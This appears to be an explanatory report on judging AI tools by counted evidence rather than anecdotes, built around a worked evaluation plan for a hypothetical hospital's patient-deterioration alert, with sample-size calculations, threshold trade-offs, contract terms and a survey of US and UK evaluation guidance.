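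How much one error should count depends on how many cases came before it. Suppose a buyer thinks a tool has an 80% chance of being good, meaning it makes one error per 1,000 cases, and a 20% chance of being poor, meaning it makes one per 100.

- If the tool gets its very first case wrong, the chance that it is good falls from 80% to about 29%.
- If it makes one error in its first 500 cases, the chance that it is good rises to about 97%, because a poor tool would probably have made about five.

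An error might look the same and make the same headline whether the tool has handled few cases or many. A buyer who hears about the error without the number of cases can't tell whether to trust the tool less or more.

This calculation treats errors as independent, but sometimes they share a cause. Toronto's kidney model failed on all its new images because of their file format, so a single strange result might have justified stopping it while somebody looked for the cause. A severe error can justify a pause for the same reason. But it is a mistake to treat the pause as a final judgment on the tool before anyone knows how common the fault is or what would replace the tool.

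The MASAI breast screening trial suggests what patients could lose if a screening service rejected AI too quickly. Between screenings, 82 women in the AI-supported group learned that they had breast cancer, compared with 93 in the standard group. AI-supported screening also found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women. A journalist could write a moving and accurate article about any of the 82 women. If a similar service stopped using AI because of one such article, doctors would find those 14 cancers per 10,000 women screened later or not at all. Some of these cancers might never have caused harm, so the loss would be smaller than 14 lives, but nobody would write about the women affected because nobody would know who they were.

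The driverless taxi company Cruise never recovered from an accident in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

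The regulators had more evidence than a frightening story. They said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and a company that does that is hard to supervise whatever its crash rate. The accident also showed that the car could fail to recognise that someone was underneath it. Earlier in 2023 Cruise had published a comparison with human drivers that favoured its cars, but it covered only their first million driverless miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities it serves have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every five million miles. Cruise's comparison is therefore too small to show whether the cars San Francisco lost were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

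## An evidence plan for one deployment

A hypothetical hospital is considering buying software that warns nurses when a patient is becoming dangerously ill. The hospital has 20,000 adult stays a year. In about 800 of them (4%), the patient deteriorates, meaning they need emergency treatment, move unexpectedly to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die unexpectedly. The vendor offers three stories of patients the alert saved, and says the alert has 75% sensitivity and 30% precision.

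These numbers are made up, and they are much better than the 33% and 12% that researchers measured for Epic's sepsis model, so the hospital shouldn't assume it will achieve them.

The hospital should find out how accurate the alert is before testing whether patients benefit, because a live trial of an alert that is nearly always wrong would waste the nurses' time. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, recommends a similar order in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*. The framework has four levels, starting with whether the AI behaves as intended, and J-PAL advises funders not to ask for impact evaluations too early.

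### What to write down before launch

Before anyone sees a result, the hospital should write down:

- The claim. Doctors will reach deteriorating patients sooner if nurses get the alert.
- The unit counted. This is one hospital stay, however many alerts it sets off. If the patient deteriorates, the stay counts as flagged only if an alert came in the 24 hours before, so an alert five days too early is a miss.
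- The acceptable accuracy. Precision must be at least 20% and sensitivity at least 60%.
- The result that would end the project. The hospital will stop if the 95% range for either figure lies wholly below its limit, or if a comparison between wards doesn't show that doctors arrive sooner.
- What happens if the range includes the limit. The hospital will extend the silent trial once, by three months.

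People who choose the measure afterwards can nearly always find one that looks good, such as the results on night shifts or on one ward.

The hospital also needs a record of how things work now. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), from the UK government's Evaluation Task Force, advises evaluators to document existing practice precisely before an AI tool arrives. Here that means measuring how long deteriorating patients wait for a doctor and how often nurses notice the deterioration without software.

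### How many cases to check in the silent trial

The hospital then runs the alert for six months without showing it to staff. If the vendor's figures are right, the 10,000 stays will divide like this:

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 300 | 700 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,900 |

The hospital doesn't know these counts yet and has to estimate them by reviewing patients' charts. The usual formula for the number of alerts to review is:

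n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected precision, m is the margin of error the hospital will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% range.

| Expected precision | Alerts to review for a margin of 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 865 |
| 30% | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |

A precision of 50% needs the largest sample, so 385 randomly chosen alerts are enough for a margin of error of five percentage points, whatever the precision turns out to be. The hospital needs all 385 because it wants to predict the precision of future alerts. If it cared only about these 1,000, about 280 would be enough. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many alerts.

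Reviewers learn far less about misses from the same number of checks. About one unflagged stay in 90 contains a miss, so reviewers who check 385 of them should expect to find about four. Finding four would give a 95% range of 0.28% to 2.6%, or about 26 to 238 misses among the 9,000 unflagged stays, so the alert's sensitivity could be anywhere from 56% to 92%. To estimate sensitivity within about five points by random sampling, reviewers would have to read about 3,400 charts, which would take nearly 570 hours at ten minutes each.

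The hospital can get a better estimate by looking first where misses are likely. Its records already list cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths, unplanned moves to intensive care and calls to the emergency team. Suppose 250 of the unflagged stays have such an entry, and reviewers who read all 250 find 85 misses. In the others, the team may have come for a patient who had only fainted. The reviewers also read a random 1,000 of the remaining 8,750 charts and find two misses, which suggests about 18 in that group. The estimated sensitivity is about 75%, with a range from 67% to 78%. The true range is a little wider, because the 300 correct alerts are also an estimate.

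This means reviewing 1,250 charts instead of 3,400. A language model could reduce the work further by reading every unflagged chart and sending the suspicious ones to human reviewers, as long as people still check a random sample of the rest.

The table gives the checking workload for the whole plan, at ten minutes a chart, with a second reviewer repeating one chart in ten.

| Stage | Alerts | Unflagged stays with an emergency entry | Other unflagged stays | Hours |
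|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, 6 months | 385 | 250 | 1,000 | about 300 |
| Limited launch, 6 months | 192 | 250 | 300 | about 136 |
| Each later year | 384 | 500 | 600 | about 272 |

### Weighing false positives against misses

The silent trial also produces the data for choosing the alert's threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would have caught 40 more of the deteriorating patients at the price of 960 more false positives. The hospital can compare the two settings by expressing the cost of a miss as a multiple, r, of the cost of a false positive:

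total cost = false positives + (r × misses)

| Threshold | False positives | Misses | Total cost if r = 10 | Total cost if r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 700 | 100 | 1,700 | 5,700 |
| Lower | 1,660 | 60 | 2,260 | 4,660 |

The standard threshold is better if a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, and the lower threshold is better if a miss is 50 times as bad. The two are equally good at r = 24, because the lower threshold adds 24 false positives for each extra patient it catches (960 ÷ 40).

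The doctors and nurses only have to decide whether they would accept 24 more false alarms to catch one more patient. Nobody can say exactly how many wasted visits are as bad as one missed patient, but this decision doesn't require an exact value of r.

They should count only the harm that an alert could have prevented. Nurses will already know that many of these patients are getting worse, so an alert adds little. In the Michigan study of Epic's model, only 22% of the correct alerts concerned patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time. If a miss does as much harm as 50 false positives when nobody else has noticed the patient, but that is true of only 22% of misses, the average miss does as much harm as 11 false positives. The standard threshold is then the better choice.

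The calculation also treats every false positive as equally harmful, but nurses who get nine false alarms a day instead of four may start ignoring alerts, including the correct ones. A hospital that is unsure should therefore favor fewer alerts at first.

### A limited launch with comparison wards

If the alert passes the silent trial, the hospital switches it on in ten randomly chosen wards and leaves it hidden in ten others for six months. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomising who gets access first when a tool will arrive gradually anyway. It also recommends consulting an ethics committee about withholding a tool from some people. The software should keep running in the comparison wards so the hospital can compare patients who set off a visible alert with similar patients who set off a hidden one.

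The trial is too small to show whether the alert saves lives. Each group will have about 200 deteriorating patients. If a quarter of them have a cardiac arrest or die, that is 50 in each group, and chance could easily produce a gap of nearly 20. Only a fall of about 40% in these events would be distinguishable from chance.

The hospital can measure the wait for a doctor much better, because every deteriorating patient contributes a waiting time. If waits typically vary by about four hours from patient to patient, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a 67-minute improvement. The chance is somewhat lower in practice, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar waits. A shorter wait doesn't prove that more patients survive, but if doctors arrive no sooner, the alert probably isn't helping.

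### Routine checks and renewal

After the launch, reviewers check 32 random alerts a month. One month's sample has a margin of error of about 16 points, so a single bad month is weak evidence of a problem, but a year's sample of 384 reduces the margin to five points. Each month they also read the charts of all unflagged patients with an emergency entry, about 42 people, and of 50 others chosen at random.

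Judging alerts becomes harder once staff act on them. If a nurse responds to an alert and treatment prevents the emergency, the chart may look like that of a patient who was never in danger. A reviewer who went only by the outcome would count these successes as false positives. So reviewers should judge whether the patient was getting worse when the alert went off, using measurements taken before anyone responded.

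If the vendor updates the software, the old results may no longer apply. The hospital could run the new version silently beside the old one for a month, on about 1,670 stays, and review only the stays where the two disagree. The stays where they agree don't affect which version is more accurate.

The hospital should decide whether to renew well before the contract's notice deadline. It compares the year's figures with the limits it wrote down at the start, and also takes into account the fees, checking and false alarms. At 15 minutes a visit, answering 2,000 alerts a year takes 500 hours, about 350 of them on false positives. The hospital might reasonably decline to renew even an accurate alert if the limited launch had shown only a tiny benefit.

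### Records to keep

These checks need the following records for every stay:

- Every score the tool produced and when, including scores too low to set off an alert.
- The version of the tool and the threshold in use.
- Whether staff could see the alert.
- What the nurse or doctor did, and when. "No action" and "unknown" must be separate entries, and a blank should count as "unknown". Otherwise the hospital will have the same problem as the Los Angeles police, whose software entered "no action taken" whenever officers selected nothing.
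- Whether the patient really deteriorated, with the evidence, the reviewer's name and a separate entry for "unknown".

General record-keeping rules may not require the hospital to keep all of this. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells US agencies that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether an AI output is a record depends on factors such as whether staff rely on it in a decision, and agencies may destroy some short-lived records as soon as they no longer need them. A score that set off an alert would probably count as a record, but a low score that nobody saw might well not, and reviewers need those low scores to find cases the tool missed. The hospital should therefore set its own retention period, long enough to cover the renewal decision.

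### Contract terms

The hospital has most bargaining power before it signs, so it should ask for these terms at the start:

- Access to all the scores and logs, including after the contract ends.
- The ability to run the alert silently and to hide it on chosen wards.
- The right to test the software on data the vendor hasn't seen.
- The right to publish the results, good or bad, without the vendor's approval.
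- Notice before any update, and the right to stay on the old version or go back to it.
- The right to leave without penalty if the alert falls below the written limits.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), says that US federal agencies' contracts must let them evaluate a tool regularly, for example every three or six months. In its own tests, an agency must use data it has defined. The memo advises, but doesn't require, agencies to keep these data from the vendor and make them as similar as possible to the data in real use. It only encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version when an update performs badly.

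The memo also doesn't protect an agency's ability to publish test results. It only bars contracts from preventing internal disclosure. If a vendor can block publication, other hospitals will see mostly the good results.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the US government's buying, has a newer clause on updates. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, vendors have seven calendar days to report a material change that degrades performance, and the agency can suspend use of the product at any time. The invented hospital gets about 38 alerts a week, so it would be better off with notice before the change. The clause probably wouldn't cover its alert, because it applies to products built on large language models, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause's provision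 overriding conflicting terms of service is worth copying into any contract, because it stops a vendor from using those terms to take back a right.

Tying payment to performance can also help, but only if the formula is right. Under New York's gunshot detection contract, false alerts raised the vendor's score.

### A one-page report

After the alert has run on every ward for a full year, the hospital could publish a page like this one, which uses invented results.

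| | Result | Out of how many |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and period | Version 4.2, standard threshold, no updates, January to December | 20,000 stays |
| Success story | A nurse answering an alert found a patient bleeding internally, and surgeons operated within the hour | One of about 600 correct alerts among 2,000. Ward staff chose it. |
| Failure story | A patient with pneumonia went to intensive care without an alert | One of about 200 misses among 800 patients who deteriorated. Reviewers chose it. |
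| Alerts reviewed | 115 correct, 254 wrong, 15 unknown | 384 chosen at random from 2,000 |
| Precision | 30% if the unknown alerts were wrong, 34% if they were correct | The same 384, with a margin of about five points |
| Misses with an emergency entry | 170 | All 500 unflagged stays with an entry |
| Other misses | 1 found, about 29 estimated | 600 chosen at random from 17,500 |
| Sensitivity | About 75% (range: 64% to 78%) | About 800 patients who deteriorated |
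| Staff response | 1,640 visits, 210 no action, 150 unknown | 2,000 alerts |
| Benefit in the limited launch | Doctors arrived 70 minutes sooner (range: 23 to 117) | About 200 deteriorating patients in each group of wards |

The hospital's press office can tell the success story vividly, as long as readers can see beside it how many other alerts were correct, how many were wrong and who picked the story. The failure story is published with the same kind of information, since a journalist could otherwise use it to suggest that the alert usually fails.

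### What official guidance asks for

Much of this plan is similar to British guidance for police forces. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025) advises forces to keep testing a tool after they roll it out, to test riskier tools more, and to consider independent evaluators for those. It calls a randomised trial the most robust method, and recommends comparing groups before and after the launch where a trial isn't feasible. It also advises forces to find out whether officers simply accept the tool's output, and to share evaluations whatever the result.

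But it gives no sample sizes and doesn't ask a force to decide in advance what result would count as failure. The College says forces can ask the supplier to pay for an independent evaluation by arguing that it would make the product more attractive to other forces. A supplier that pays for that reason will hope for a good result, so the force should keep control of the data and of publication.

The Evaluation Task Force's guidance covers central government and public services. It focuses on whether a tool improves outcomes and leaves technical testing to other documents. A hospital that followed only this guidance could compare wards well and still not know how many patients the alert missed.

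US federal agencies are under stricter rules. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that assessing patients' risk falls into this category. A Veterans Affairs hospital using the deterioration alert would therefore normally have to do all of the following, while a private or city hospital would not:

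1. Test the tool before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions.
2. Write an impact assessment that compares the tool with existing practice, and have someone in the agency who didn't help develop it review the assessment.
3. Monitor the tool's performance.
4. Train the staff who use it.
5. Provide human oversight.
6. Give the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
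7. Take feedback from users and the public.

If the tool doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also issue written waivers of individual requirements for other uses.

The silent trial would meet the testing requirement, and the routine checks would meet the monitoring requirement. The federal rules also include a way for patients and families to report problems, which the hospital's plan lacks. Patients and families may know about a delay that was never recorded in the chart. The rules are vaguer than the plan on error rates, because an agency must be ready to stop using a tool that isn't performing "at an appropriate level" but can decide what that level is.

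Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact tools in use and had withdrawn or retired four others. Some departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update. The Department of Energy had reclassified its two high-impact tools as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The change may well have been right, since both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In August, the government's personnel office advised that some uses of AI in evaluating job applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

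### Whether a small hospital can afford this

The silent trial and limited launch take about 436 hours of chart review in the first year, nearly as much time as answering a year's alerts. Many organisations would struggle to find that time. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that even Veterans Affairs has had difficulty getting enough technical staff and money for AI and complying with federal policy on it. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Sampling partly addresses the problem, since reviewers check only a fraction of the outputs.

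Smaller hospitals would also have fewer charts to review. One with 2,000 stays a year would get about 200 alerts and have about 50 unflagged patients with an emergency entry. Its staff could read all 250 charts in 42 hours a year. They would know the alert's precision for that year without sampling error and find about 17 of the 20 misses. They couldn't measure sensitivity precisely, because 20 misses could easily become 12 or 28 the next year by chance.

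A small hospital can't run a useful comparison between wards on its own, but it can join others. If ten hospitals the size of the invented one ran the same trial together, they would have about 500 deaths and cardiac arrests in each group instead of 50. They could then detect a fall of about 12% instead of 40%. Each hospital would still need its own accuracy check, because an average over all ten could hide one where the alert fails, as Toronto's kidney model failed on a different image format.

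Public bodies have begun to make it easier to share evidence. The UK's Evaluation Task Force has launched a registry meant to hold evaluations from across government, and the College of Policing collects evaluations by police forces and lists sources of funding. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that US agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later purchases.

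The amount of checking can also depend on the stakes. For a tool that suggests meeting times, user reports are enough, because users will notice most mistakes and the harm is small. For a deterioration alert, the smallest defensible check is probably a review of 97 random alerts and of every unflagged patient with an emergency entry. In the invented hospital's six-month silent trial, this review would take about 58 hours. It would estimate precision to within ten percentage points and give a minimum number of misses, but not a full estimate of sensitivity. A hospital that can't spare that much time will also struggle to answer the alerts, and would do better to wait until a similar hospital has published its results.
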